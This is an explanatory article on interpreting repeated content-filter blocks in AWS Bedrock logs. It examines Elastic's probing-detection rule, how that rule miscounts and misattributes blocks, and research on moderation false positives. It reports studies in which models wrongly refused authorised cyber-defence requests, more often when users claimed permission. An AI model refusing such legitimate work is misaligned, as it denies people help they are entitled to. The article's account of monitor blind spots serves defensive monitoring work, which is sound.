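# Do repeated blocked requests show that someone is probing a language model's limits?

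## What a blocked request is and what it is taken to show

Companies that run language models usually check users' prompts and the model's responses with a content filter, a separate classifier that looks for listed kinds of harm. A block is a decision by the filter to stop a prompt or a response, and the system logs it with a category and often a confidence level. Security teams watch these logs, and some of their tools treat several blocks from one account as a sign that somebody is deliberately testing what the model will and will not do.

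Take an invented account at a company that uses Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers language models. One afternoon its log shows this:

| Time | Type | Confidence | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14:02 | MISCONDUCT | HIGH | BLOCKED |
| 14:09 | MISCONDUCT | HIGH | BLOCKED |
| 14:17 | MISCONDUCT | HIGH | BLOCKED |
| 14:26 | MISCONDUCT | HIGH | BLOCKED |
| 14:41 | MISCONDUCT | HIGH | BLOCKED |
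| 14:55 | MISCONDUCT | HIGH | BLOCKED |

The last three columns follow AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter*, the reference page for a single filter record. Bedrock uses the label "misconduct" for content that seeks or gives information about crime, or about harming, defrauding or exploiting others. Six such blocks are enough to trigger *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected* (2024), a detection rule from the security company Elastic. The rule describes the pattern as persistent misuse or an attempt to probe the model's "ethical boundaries".

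Quite different afternoons could have produced this log:

- A fraud analyst at a bank pastes in six scam messages that customers have forwarded, and asks how each one works.
- A novelist wants a chapter about a cheque forger to sound right and keeps asking about the details.
- A chat program resends an early message, which the filter blocked, every time the user types something new.
- A tester works through a list of forbidden prompts because her employer wants to check the filter before launch. (Elastic itself gives new model deployments and tests of policy updates as examples of false positives.)
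- A curious user has heard that the model won't discuss certain things and wants to see where the line is. He has no use for the answers.
- Someone wants to cheat an elderly relative out of her savings, and rewrites the request after each block.

Reading the prompts would quickly rule out several of these. But a reviewer can read them only if the customer has switched on Bedrock's invocation logs, where blocked content appears as plain text, according to AWS's *Create your guardrail*. Without those logs, a reviewer has little more than the six rows.

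### The path of a request

Bedrock calls a customer's set of filters a guardrail. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the route as follows:

1. The guardrail checks the incoming prompt against every policy that the customer has configured, in parallel.
2. If the prompt fails, Bedrock discards the model's work and returns a message that the customer chose in advance.
3. If the prompt passes, the guardrail checks the model's response in the same way.
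4. If the response fails, Bedrock replaces it with a preset message or masks the sensitive parts. Otherwise the response reaches the application unchanged.

Microsoft describes a similar arrangement for Azure OpenAI, where classifiers run over both the prompt and the completion.

The filter checks both prompts and responses, so it can block text that the user never wrote. For example, a tutorial in AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* sets up a guardrail against heavy metal music, then suggests testing the output side with a request to list all genres of rock music. The request doesn't mention heavy metal, but the model's answer does, so the guardrail blocks the answer. Misconduct blocks can arise in the same way, because the definition in AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* covers responses that provide information as well as prompts that seek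 it. Anyone attributing a block to a user should therefore first check whether the filter stopped the prompt or the response.

Even on the input side, the user's latest message may not be the cause of a block. Unless the developer marks out particular passages, the guardrail checks all the messages the application sends, and a chat program commonly sends the whole conversation with each new turn. If the program keeps a blocked message in that history, the guardrail can block the next turn too, even if the user has moved on to something harmless. This is how one offending message could cause six blocks in the chat program in the list above.

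Records can also overstate the number of blocks. When Bedrock blocks something through this interface, the response carries the stop reason "guardrail_intervened". AWS warns that the same stop reason appears when a filter has only masked a name or an email address and the user has received a usable answer. The two cases differ only in the detailed trace, which the developer has to enable. Customers can also run a filter in detect mode, which, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, reports what the filter found but takes no action. A careful count of blocks therefore relies on the action field, because a count of stop reasons or detections will include events in which nothing was blocked.

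### Blocks and refusals

A refusal is an answer in which the model itself declines to do what the user asked. A block and a refusal can look almost identical to the user, since both may be a polite sentence beginning with "Sorry", but they look very different in the logs. AWS's *MessageStopEvent* lists stop reasons for a guardrail's intervention and for filtered content, but none for a refusal. When the model writes that it can't help with something, the response normally ends with the stop reason "end_turn", as any other finished answer does.

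The terminology can mislead anyone who compares providers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the stop reason "refusal" when a safety classifier intervenes, which is a block in the sense used here. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes these blocks from refusals that the model itself generates, which arrive as standard text. A monitoring system that checks for the "refusal" stop reason will find the classifiers' blocks but miss the model's own refusals. One that checks only for errors will miss both, because Anthropic returns even the classifiers' blocks as successful responses.

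A system that counts blocks may therefore miss refusals entirely, which can lead it to undercount probing by people who word their prompts carefully. Suppose two people each ask six times for help with cheque fraud. One uses blunt words, and the filter blocks every prompt. The other writes more carefully, so the prompts pass the filter, and the model refuses all six in ordinary prose. Only the first account triggers an alert, although the second person may well be the more skilful prober. The count also depends on the filter's settings, since a stricter filter blocks prompts that a looser one would have left for the model to refuse. To include refusals in the count, the operator has to read the answers or run another classifier over them.

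### Three questions behind one alert

An alert about repeated blocks runs together three separate claims. It helps to put them as questions:

1. Was the content really of the kind that the label names?
2. Was the repetition deliberate, in the sense that someone kept sending requests in order to find out what would get through?
3. Was the purpose harmful?

Filters misjudge some content. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a post on Microsoft's help forum, a developer reports that the filter labelled an instruction in French "Sexual (medium)". The instruction told a chatbot to ask new users whether they preferred the formal or the informal word for "you". One complaint doesn't show how common such errors are. Anthropic's billing rules are a little more informative. According to *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier declines a request before any output, the company charges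 for it only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, these include biology but not cybersecurity or the general category for harms without a category of their own. This suggests that labels are more reliable in some categories than in others.

Even a high confidence level does not show what the user wants. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, it means that the text is likely to belong to the category. The fraud analyst's prompts contain real scams, so the filter has arguably got the category right, but she wants the scams explained. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a paper on training safety classifiers, draws this distinction in its instructions for labelling prompts, which treat a prompt about a sensitive topic as usually safe and a prompt that promotes or enables the thing itself as harmful.

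Even if all six labels are correct, it doesn't follow that anyone was testing the system. The analyst sends six prompts because she has six scams to examine, and she would prefer that the filter block none of them. Software can also increase the number of blocks by retrying requests automatically. Anthropic lets developers name up to three fallback models to retry a declined request, so one message from one person can lead to four declines if all four models decline it.

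A reformulation is a new attempt at a blocked or refused request in different words or with a different stated purpose. It looks more deliberate than resending the same request, and it does show that somebody reacted to the block or refusal, but that person may only be trying to get on with the work. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* includes sample code that suggests rephrasing or modifying the request after a decline.

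Someone can deliberately repeat blocked requests to find the limits without wanting help with a crime, as the tester and the curious user did. Conversely, a person who openly asks for help with six different frauds and never thinks about the filter is not probing, but he is a more serious concern than the curious user.

Purpose is the hardest of the three to establish from text, because the same words can serve opposite ends. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote a benign and a malicious motive for each of 45 queries that look neutral on their own. One query asks for classic jokes, which the person wants either for a coffee-table book or to use against particular groups. The researchers kept a query only if at least five of six human annotators agreed with an automated judge on its motives. The annotators could agree because they saw the motive written out, whereas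 a log that held only the query would give them no basis for judging it.

Other researchers have built this uncertainty into their methods. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a grading prompt classifies users' intent as definitely benign, unclear or definitely malicious. Intent is unclear, for example, when a user requests code to get back into their own account, since the same code could be used to break into someone else's. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test of how models adapt to intent, writes the same underlying task in benign, dual-use and malicious versions. It does this because malicious prompts collected separately may also be more specific or technical, and a model might respond to that difference instead of the intent. All of these prompts are constructed, so they show that one task can have several purposes, but not how often the purpose is unclear in real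 logs.

For the six histories, plausible answers look like this:

| History | Content of the labelled kind? | Deliberate probing? | Harmful purpose? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud analyst | Yes, in the pasted scams | No | No |
| Novelist | Arguably | Probably not | No |
| Chat program that resends | Perhaps, in one message | No | Depends on that message |
| Authorised tester | Yes | Yes | No |
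| Curious user | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person planning a fraud | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last row has a plain yes in all three columns.

### Terms for weighing an alert

The numbers in these examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate probing | Sending requests in order to find out what a model or its filter will and will not allow, for whatever motive | The curious user tries five wordings to see which one passes |
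| Malicious probing | Deliberate probing done to obtain help with something harmful | The person planning a fraud does the same, and wants to use the answer |
| False positive (of a request) | A harmless request that the filter blocks | The filter stops a question about French manners |
| False positive (of an account) | A harmless account that the monitoring system flags | The fraud analyst's account triggers an alert |
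| Base rate | The share of all accounts that are in fact probing, before anyone considers an alert | 20 accounts in 10,000 are probing, or 0.2% |
| Precision | The share of alerts that point to real probing | 10 of 50 alerts lead to an account that was probing, or 20% |
| Likelihood ratio | How many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the account is probing than if it is not | Six blocks in an hour occur in 30% of probing accounts and 3% of the others, a ratio of 10 |

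A false positive about a request can occur without a false positive about the account, and vice versa. In the tester's case, every block is correct, yet the account is harmless. An account used for probing can also have a few requests blocked by mistake.

People also calculate the false positive rate in more than one way. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) distinguishes false positives as a share of harmless items from false positives as a share of all items. It prefers the second because a team can use it directly to estimate how many false alarms a given volume of data will produce. Neither figure is the share of alerts that turn out to be wrong, which is what a reviewer notices and equals one minus precision. Alert volumes can be large. In a FireEye survey cited in the review, 37 percent of the security executives polled at large enterprises said they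 received more than 10,000 alerts a month.

Precision also depends on what the alert is meant to detect. The authorised tester is a correct hit if the target is deliberate probing, but a false positive if it is malicious probing. Elastic, for example, classes tests of policy updates as false positives. The same set of alerts can therefore have high precision for deliberate probing and low precision for malicious probing, and a vendor that quotes one figure should say which it means.

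## How a request comes to be labelled misconduct

All six rows in the example log have the type MISCONDUCT and the confidence HIGH. MISCONDUCT is one of six categories in Bedrock's content filter, and the customer chooses which confidence levels lead to a block.

### The six categories

AWS lists the categories as hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attack. A prompt attack is an attempt to get round the safeguards, for example with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model ignore its rules. Someone who tests the filter in this way may leave PROMPT_ATTACK entries in the log. The example log has none, but this is only weak evidence that nobody was probing, because the customer may not have switched the category on and a person can also probe with plain questions.

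AWS defines hate, insults and violence by how a text treats people or things. Hateful text discriminates against people or dehumanises them because of their identity, insulting text mocks or belittles, and violent text glorifies or threatens injury. Misconduct is instead defined by information, as text that "seeks or provides information about engaging in criminal activity", which extends to "harming, defrauding, or taking advantage of a person, group or institution". A bank clerk can therefore hardly ask how card fraud works without meeting the misconduct definition, whereas a student can ask about a massacre without glorifying it.

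The wording is ambiguous. "Engaging in" could mean instructions for committing a crime, or any account of how people commit one. "Taking advantage of" could include legal conduct, such as high-pressure selling. The definition also has no exception for people who want the information in order to prevent a crime, report on it or write a story about it.

Some developers may never see the definition of misconduct. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*, the reference page for configuring the filter in code, lists MISCONDUCT and PROMPT_ATTACK as valid types but defines only hate, insults, sexual content and violence.

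### From a confidence level to a block

The filter rates each prompt and response in every category as NONE, LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH. The customer then chooses a filter strength for each category, and the strengths have the same four names. This is confusing, because a low strength blocks only high-confidence content. AWS sets out the combinations:

| Filter strength | Confidence levels blocked | Confidence levels allowed |
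| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No filtering | All four |
| Low | HIGH | MEDIUM, LOW, NONE |
| Medium | HIGH, MEDIUM | LOW, NONE |
| High | HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW | NONE |

One statement can receive different levels in different categories. AWS gives the example of a statement rated HIGH for hate, MEDIUM for violence, LOW for insults and NONE for sexual content. Something similar could happen to a shopkeeper who has received a letter demanding protection money. The letter calls him an idiot and threatens to smash his windows, and he pastes it into a chatbot to ask what he should do. Suppose that the filter rates his message as follows, and that the customer has set the same strength for every category:

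| Category | Confidence | Block at Low? | Block at Medium? | Block at High? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misconduct | HIGH | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Violence | MEDIUM | No | Yes | Yes |
| Insults | LOW | No | No | Yes |
| Sexual | NONE | No | No | No |

The filter blocks the message at every strength except None. Raising the strength only increases the number of categories that would justify the block, from one to three, so a tool that counted labels instead of messages might count his message three times.

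The example log doesn't show how strict the customer's filter was, because all six blocks have HIGH confidence and the filter would have made them at Low, Medium or High strength. The setting matters a great deal for weaker matches. At High strength, the filter blocks even text that it rates LOW, which may be a question that merely touches on crime. Some security guidance encourages stricter settings. For example, Trend Micro's *Configure Content Filter Strength for Bedrock Guardrails*, an audit rule from a security company, recommends at least Medium for misconduct and four other categories, in both prompts and responses.

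The number of blocks can also change while the users and settings stay the same. AWS periodically updates the models behind its guardrails, and the updates apply automatically. The filter could rate the same prompt MEDIUM one month and HIGH the next. If several accounts start getting misconduct blocks in the same week, it is worth ruling out an update before looking for a common motive.

The Standard tier, one of the two versions of the filter, also checks comments, variable names and pieces of text inside code. A developer who asks for help with a fraud-detection program could therefore submit harmless code full of names like "stolen_card" and "fake_invoice", which the filter would take into account.

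Prompts and responses have separate filter strengths, which makes it easier for an innocent prompt to end in a block. Suppose a customer sets misconduct to Low for prompts and Medium for responses. A user asks why the investors in a famous pyramid scheme lost their money. The filter rates the question NONE, so it passes. The answer explains how the organiser paid early investors with later investors' money, and the filter rates it MEDIUM because it provides information about defrauding people. The log now contains a misconduct block triggered only by the model's text.

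Customers can also set the content filter's action separately for prompts and responses. For example, the filter can block responses but only record what it detects in prompts. With those settings, it blocks only text the model wrote.

### What "high confidence" means

A HIGH rating reflects how clearly a request fits a category, not how severe the harm is or what the user intends. A filter could reasonably rate a question about sneaking into a cinema without paying as HIGH, because it is clearly about dishonest conduct, although the offence is trivial. A vaguely worded question about how to get a confused relative to sign a bank form might get LOW, although the harm could be serious. The shopkeeper's letter is an obvious case of extortion, but he is the victim.

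Another part of Bedrock makes the confusion more likely. A set of individual checks, which AWS documents in *Example configurations, results, and scores*, returns a "severityScore" between 0 and 1 for each category. But AWS explains that a higher score indicates a stronger match to the category. A text that scores 0.8 for violence is therefore a stronger match than one that scores 0.2, but not necessarily more violent.

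A HIGH confidence rating can be wrong even about how a request should be classified. AWS attaches no percentage to HIGH, so a customer can't tell from the label whether 80% or 99% of such ratings are correct. Research on other systems gives some reason for caution. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had language models and dedicated moderation models decide whether to flag about 1,400 items from seven existing safety tests. Roughly half the items were harmless. Hu then compared each system's confidence with its accuracy.

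All six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 13 to 37 percentage points. The worst was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, which wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items, often with near certainty. Its gap on the harmless items was 73 points.

The four dedicated moderation models, or guard models, did better, with an average gap of 13 points on tests that didn't overlap with their known training data, against about 21 for the general-purpose models. Bedrock's filter is presumably closer to a guard model than to a general chatbot, but Hu didn't test it. The even mix of harmful and harmless items also makes the systems look better. If only one request in a hundred were harmful, as could easily be the case in ordinary traffic, a larger share of the same filter's flags would be wrong.

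### Legitimate work that fits the definition

Many people have to ask about crime in order to do their jobs. These invented requests all arguably fall under the misconduct definition:

| Work | Request | Information sought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud prevention | Which details suggest that this supplier's invoice is fake? | How people defraud companies |
| Journalism | How do owners of luxury flats use shell companies to hide stolen money? | How people launder money |
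| Law | What would show that my client knew the goods were stolen? | How people handle stolen goods, and what proves it |
| Fiction | How would a forger in the 1950s make a new cheque look old? | How to forge a document |
| Security | How does this malicious program survive a restart? | How attackers keep control of a computer |

The novelist's question asks for a method, so it would count as misconduct even on a narrow reading of the definition. The lawyer's question is mainly about evidence, and only a broad reading would include it. The novelist is no more dangerous than the lawyer, but the text of the novelist's question more closely resembles a request for criminal help.

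This problem is acute in security work because defenders spend much of their time studying attacks. The most direct evidence also comes from this field. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The organisers authorise the whole exercise, so the researchers could treat every request as legitimate.

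The conversations involved three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers searched the answers for typical refusal phrases and counted outright refusals, polite deflections and answers that avoided useful detail. By this measure, the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. The rate was 19.5% for Claude, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama.

The researchers looked for eleven security-sensitive words in the requests, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained at least one of them and 11.2% of the rest. The refusal rate also varied by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means making a computer more secure, 34.3% of those about malware analysis, and none of those about analysing logs.

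We can't conclude from this comparison that the words caused the refusals, because requests that mention exploits may also ask for different things. Campbell and colleagues also found that the presence of sensitive terms and claims of authorisation predicted refusals only slightly better than chance. A classifier that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning did much better. They interpret this to mean that models react to how closely a request resembles harmful ones, and that sensitive words are part of the resemblance.

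More surprisingly, the study found that models refused more often when students claimed authorisation, such as by saying they were on the defending team or taking part in a competition. The models refused 21.8% of requests with such a claim and 11.6% of those without. When the researchers rewrote the requests to remove the claim but keep the task, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which is better evidence because it compares the same tasks. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks, since attackers often make them. A typed claim is in any case easy to fake, unlike the verified permission that access programmes for security workers can provide.

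The study's highest refusal rate was for requests that contained both a sensitive term and a claim of authorisation, which the models refused half the time. This rate deserves less weight because the published percentages imply that only about ten of the roughly 120 requests with a sensitive term also claimed authorisation. One or two different answers would have changed the rate considerably.

The automatic search probably inflates all the rates. Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, whereas the search had marked 50%, so they describe their rates as upper bounds. Their check can't be used to correct the overall rate of 12.2%, because a sample with so many more marked refusals is very unlikely to be typical of the whole collection.

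The study measures refusals by models, not blocks by a filter, so its percentages can't be used as the error rate of Bedrock's misconduct category. It does show that automatic systems can mistake defence for attack when the two use the same language, which is also a difficulty for a filter that classifies text.

### How often filters flag harmless requests

Researchers first studied wrongful refusal in the language models themselves, using test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench, which consist largely of harmless prompts that look dangerous. More recent work has tested content filters and guard models in similar ways.

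How often a moderation system wrongly flags harmless prompts depends heavily on which prompts are tested. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested an experimental system called HERALD on seven collections of ordinary prompts, including school mathematics, programming and general knowledge. HERALD wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 1.4% of prompts on average, depending on the language model it ran on. It flagged none of the mathematics or programming prompts, but flagged between about 3% and 6% of those in Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

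Rates are usually far higher when the harmless text deals with sensitive matters. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, collected 68 documented conversations in which a chatbot had misbehaved, and then rewrote the chatbot's side to produce 68 safe versions. They ran ten moderation systems on both sets:

| System | Safe conversations flagged (of 68) | Unsafe conversations flagged (of 68) |
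| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0 | 8 |
| Perspective | 0 | 7 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 1 | 33 |
| LangChain evaluator | 8 | 47 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 12 | 29 |
| ShieldGemma | 12 | 24 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 34 |
| Mistral Moderation | 19 | 29 |
| Lakera | 33 | 38 |
| LLM Guard | 35 | 52 |

LLM Guard flagged 35 of the 68 safe conversations, a false positive rate of 51%. The paper reports 40% under "FPR" because it divides the 35 errors by all 87 flagged conversations, which gives one minus precision.

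There are several reasons not to read the table as a ranking. The safe versions keep the users' original messages. In some of these, users were trying to make the chatbot misbehave, and several systems included a detector for such attempts, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable reactions to the user. Many of the original failures also involved false information, which most filters aren't built to detect. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against using such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark.

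*Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 systems, including Bedrock, which was not among the ten. It covers eight areas of use, including finance, law and cybersecurity. For finance and law, the researchers took rules from official guidance and had a language model write five requests that broke each rule and five that complied with it. The harmful finance requests involve matters such as money laundering, insider trading and forged documents, so they come close to Bedrock's definition of misconduct. The researchers then had the harmful requests reworded to sound well-meaning.

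For each area, the paper's main results give recall, the share of harmful items that the system caught, and the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (here, the share of flagged items that really were harmful). If harmful and harmless items are equally numerous, these two figures determine the false positive rate:

false positive rate = (2 × recall ÷ F1) − recall − 1

For finance, this gives (2 × 0.530 ÷ 0.641) − 0.530 − 1, or about 0.12. The same calculation for the other two areas gives:

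| Area | F1 | Harmful items caught | Implied false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | 0.641 | 53.0% | About 12% |
| Law | 0.460 | 33.1% | About 11% |
| Cybersecurity | 0.802 | 79.7% | About 19% |

The last column is estimated from the published scores, and is only approximate if those scores are averages over several categories or if the two kinds of item are slightly unequal in number. Language models wrote the requests, so real users might phrase things differently. Still, the figures suggest that Bedrock's guardrail wrongly flags a noticeable share of harmless requests in fields where people discuss wrongdoing. It also missed almost half of the harmful finance requests and two thirds of the harmful legal ones, so an account with no blocks isn't necessarily harmless.

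Providers' filters differ sharply in what they catch. In the same test, Azure Content Safety caught none of the harmful finance requests. A company using Bedrock's filter could therefore see dozens of blocks from users asking about money laundering, while a company with identical users and Azure's filter could see none.

In Hu's comparison, the general-purpose models that flagged less harmless text tended to miss more harmful text, so designers can't simply remove the false positives. OLMo-2-7B, for example, wrongly flagged only 10% of harmless items but missed 54% of harmful ones. The guard models flagged fewer harmless items than the average general-purpose model, which flagged about a third, but ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful ones. A company that fears a single harmful answer more than many annoyed users may sensibly choose a filter that wrongly flags more harmless requests.

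No published false positive rate for the misconduct category has turned up, either from AWS or from independent researchers. AWS advertises that its safeguards help customers block up to 88% of harmful content in text and images, but that figure doesn't measure how much harmless content the filter also blocks.

A customer can estimate the rate for its own users. AWS recommends using detect mode to look for false positives. Because this mode doesn't block requests, users don't rewrite them in response, and the sample isn't full of second and third attempts. Reviewers should read some unflagged requests as well as flagged ones. If they read 200 flagged requests and no unflagged ones, and judge 60 harmless, they learn that 30% of those flags were wrong. To find out how often harmless requests are flagged, they also need to know the total number of harmless requests.

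## How blocks are counted and turned into an alert

A single block is rarely worth investigating, so security tools raise an alert only after one account has several. Elastic's rule does so when the count for one user exceeds five within an hour. Elastic publishes the rule's query, which shows that this count isn't quite the number of blocked requests.

The rule searches Bedrock's invocation logs, so a reviewer who receives this alert should normally be able to look up the prompts too.

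### The query step by step

The query is written in ES|QL, Elastic's language for searching logs. On each run it does the following:

1. It fetches the log records from the past 60 minutes.
2. Where a field holds several values, it splits the record into several rows, one for each value.
3. It keeps the rows that meet all four conditions in the table below.
4. It counts the remaining rows for each user and label, then adds up each user's counts.
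5. It returns every user whose total is more than five.

| Log field | What it holds | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `gen_ai.policy.action` | What the guardrail did | BLOCKED |
| `gen_ai.policy.name` | Which kind of policy matched | The content filter |
| `gen_ai.policy.confidence` | The confidence level | HIGH |
| `gen_ai.compliance.violation_code` | The label | Any of the six categories |
| `user.id` | The identity behind the request | None (used for grouping) |

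Each user returned by the query becomes one alert. The query drops the labels and returns only the user's identity and total number of blocks, so a reviewer has to check the logs to tell six misconduct blocks from six insult blocks. The risk score is the same whether the total is six or 600.

The query doesn't compare the account with its own past activity or with other accounts, even though the rule's name begins with "Unusual". It also doesn't account for the user's total requests, so someone with six blocks in six requests gets the same alert as someone with six in 2,000.

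The query also doesn't check whether the filter stopped a prompt or a response, so it can count a block against the user when the model wrote the blocked text. Elastic's *Amazon Bedrock*, the documentation for the software that imports the logs, lists one field for filters triggered by the request and another for filters triggered by the response, but the rule uses neither.

### How often the same blocks raise an alert

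The rule runs every ten minutes and looks back 60 minutes each time, so six successive runs normally cover each block. The number of alerts that six blocks cause, if any, depends on how close together the blocks are.

The six blocks in the example log came between 14:02 and 14:55. If each one reaches Elastic immediately, only a run between 14:55 and 15:02 covers all six. A run at 15:00 would raise an alert, but runs at 14:53 and 15:03 would not, because the earlier run would miss the last block and the later run would miss the first. With a random starting time, the chance of an alert is 70%.

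Now suppose that a program retries a blocked request and collects six blocks between 14:01 and 14:06. The runs at 14:10, 14:20, 14:30, 14:40, 14:50 and 15:00 all cover the six blocks, and each run can raise an alert. In general, the average number of alerts from six blocks is:

average alerts = (60 − minutes between the first and last block) ÷ 10

This gives 0.7 for the example log and 5.5 for the program, so the program looks far worse in a list of alerts, although it only repeated itself quickly.

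Elastic can group repeated alerts into one, a feature it calls suppression, but the published rule has no suppression setting. Elastic's *Suppress detection alerts* says that suppression isn't available for ready-made rules, and that customers who want it should copy the rule and change the copy. *Prebuilt rules*, a later page, says that customers with an Enterprise subscription can edit the ready-made rules directly. Customers who install the rule unchanged should expect repeated alerts.

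The 60 minutes are also measured by when Elastic received a record, not when the user sent the request. If log delivery stalls for a morning and then resumes, blocks from several hours can arrive together and count as one burst.

### How one request can count three times

The splitting in step 2 affects the total. A guardrail can find several things wrong with one message, so AWS's *BedrockGuardrailDetails* allows for a list of matching content filters. Bedrock's own log has a separate entry for each matching filter. In *[aws_bedrock] Ignore non-policy data under ...trace.guardrail*, chrisberkhout (2024), a contributor to Elastic's software, posted a sample that shows the label, confidence and action in the same entry.

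The rule reads separate fields for the labels, confidence levels, policies and actions instead of those entries. Each field can hold several values, and none records which confidence level belongs to which label. The query then splits the fields one after another with the MV_EXPAND command. According to Elastic's *ES|QL MV_EXPAND command*, this makes one row for each value in a field and copies all the other fields into every row. After several splits, each label appears with every confidence level, including those that belonged to other labels.

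In the simplest case, a message gets three labels (misconduct, violence and insults), all marked HIGH and BLOCKED. All four fields are keyword fields, which drop duplicate values when Elastic stores them, according to Elastic's *ES|QL multivalued fields*. The three HIGHs therefore become one, as do the three BLOCKEDs. Splitting gives 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 3 rows, all of which meet the conditions. Two such messages produce six rows, which is enough for an alert.

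The shopkeeper with the extortion letter is a stranger case. At High strength, the filter blocks his message under three labels, each with a different confidence level, so the query makes nine rows:

| Label | Row with HIGH | Row with MEDIUM | Row with LOW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misconduct | Counted | Dropped | Dropped |
| Violence | Counted, though the filter rated it MEDIUM | Dropped | Dropped |
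| Insults | Counted, though the filter rated it LOW | Dropped | Dropped |

The message adds three to his total, although only one label had high confidence. If the block puzzles him and he pastes the letter in again, his total reaches six. A low-confidence misconduct label can become high-confidence in the same way, whenever another label on the message is HIGH.

Even a single message could trigger the alert. A forum moderator might ask a chatbot to summarise a long, vicious thread that matches all six categories. If the filter blocks all six labels and rates at least one HIGH, the message counts six times. The alert would then indicate repeated blocks, although only one message had been blocked.

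Splitting can also pair one policy with another policy's action. Suppose a customer has banned bank robbery as a topic but runs the content filter in detect mode. A user asks about a famous robbery. The topic ban blocks the question, and the content filter records misconduct with HIGH confidence but takes no action. After splitting, one row lists misconduct and the content filter alongside BLOCKED, which was the topic ban's action, so the rule counts a content-filter block that never happened.

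This is an inference from the documentation, since none of Elastic's pages shows the query run on a message with several labels. The main assumption, that one record can hold several values, has good support. According to a comment in the query, it expands multi-value fields, and a related Elastic rule, *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Policy Violations Within a Single Blocked Request* (2024), counts the policies recorded for one request. A customer could test this by sending one message that sets off three filters and checking the total. If the total is three, counting distinct request identifiers, which the logs have a field for, would fix the problem.

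### From misconduct to six labels

Elastic created the rule in May 2024. The first version, *Unusual High Confidence Misconduct Blocks Detected*, counted only misconduct blocks and had a high severity rating and a risk score of 73. In November 2024, Elastic's *Protections for AWS Bedrock (#4270)* (2024) widened the rule to all six labels, lowered the severity to medium and cut the risk score to 47.

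There is no explanation for the lower rating alongside the change. The rating may be lower because insults and sexual content are often less serious than help with crime, which makes the wider rule's average alert less urgent. It may also have been chosen for consistency, since the same set of changes introduced four related rules, each with a score of 47.

The description of the rule hardly changed, so it now presents repeated insults, too, as misuse or probing. The threshold also stayed at more than five, though the way the query counted had changed considerably. The last column of this table applies each version to one copy of the shopkeeper's message, with the same caveat that the numbers are inferred:

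| Version | Labels | Severity and score | Fields split | Count for the shopkeeper's message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Misconduct | High, 73 | None | 0 |
| 3 | Misconduct | High, 73 | Label, confidence | 1 |
| 6 | All six | Medium, 47 | Label, confidence, policy | 3 |
| 8 | All six | Medium, 47 | Label, confidence, policy, action | 3 |

Version 1 probably missed his message. It compared the fields directly with HIGH and MISCONDUCT, and Elastic warns that most functions return an empty result when a field holds several values. The rule would then have missed any message with two labels, however serious. Splitting the fields was presumably meant to fix this.

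In version 3, the fix worked fairly well. The query accepted only the misconduct label, so each message could count at most once, and the total was a count of requests. Once the rule accepted all six labels, the total became a count of labels. It would have taken six blocked copies of the letter to trigger an alert in version 3, but two are enough in version 8.

Version 6 still compared the action field directly, so it probably missed messages where one policy blocked and another did something else. Version 8 splits that field too, which catches those messages but also allows the false match in the bank robbery example. Elastic's September 2026 update uses the same query as version 8.

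### One identity for many people

The rule groups everything by `user.id`, which most likely means the identity that AWS recorded for the call. That identity belongs to whoever's AWS credentials authorised the call. Elastic's list of fields has no entry for `user.id`, but it describes a similar field, `gen_ai.user.id`, as a unique identifier for the user.

The rule's instructions fit this reading. They include steps for finding out the account's role in the cloud environment and checking its permission to use Bedrock, and they describe a user that may be "a program or script". Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Prompt or Completion Containing Credentials*, a rule from the same family, likewise describes the sender as "an application or user".

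When an employee calls Bedrock with her own credentials, the identity AWS records identifies her. But if a company puts a chatbot on its website, the application usually makes all the calls, and AWS records the same identity for every customer.

An online shop's assistant might handle 3,000 messages an hour, each from a different customer. If the filter wrongly blocks one message in 500, and each blocked message gets a single HIGH label, the assistant averages six blocks an hour. The rule would raise alerts on many days, although no customer had more than one message blocked. A busier shop would reach the threshold even with a more accurate filter.

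A mistaken alert can disrupt service as well as waste the reviewer's time. Elastic's instructions recommend disabling or limiting the account during the investigation. If all customers share one identity, disabling it would cut off the assistant for every customer.

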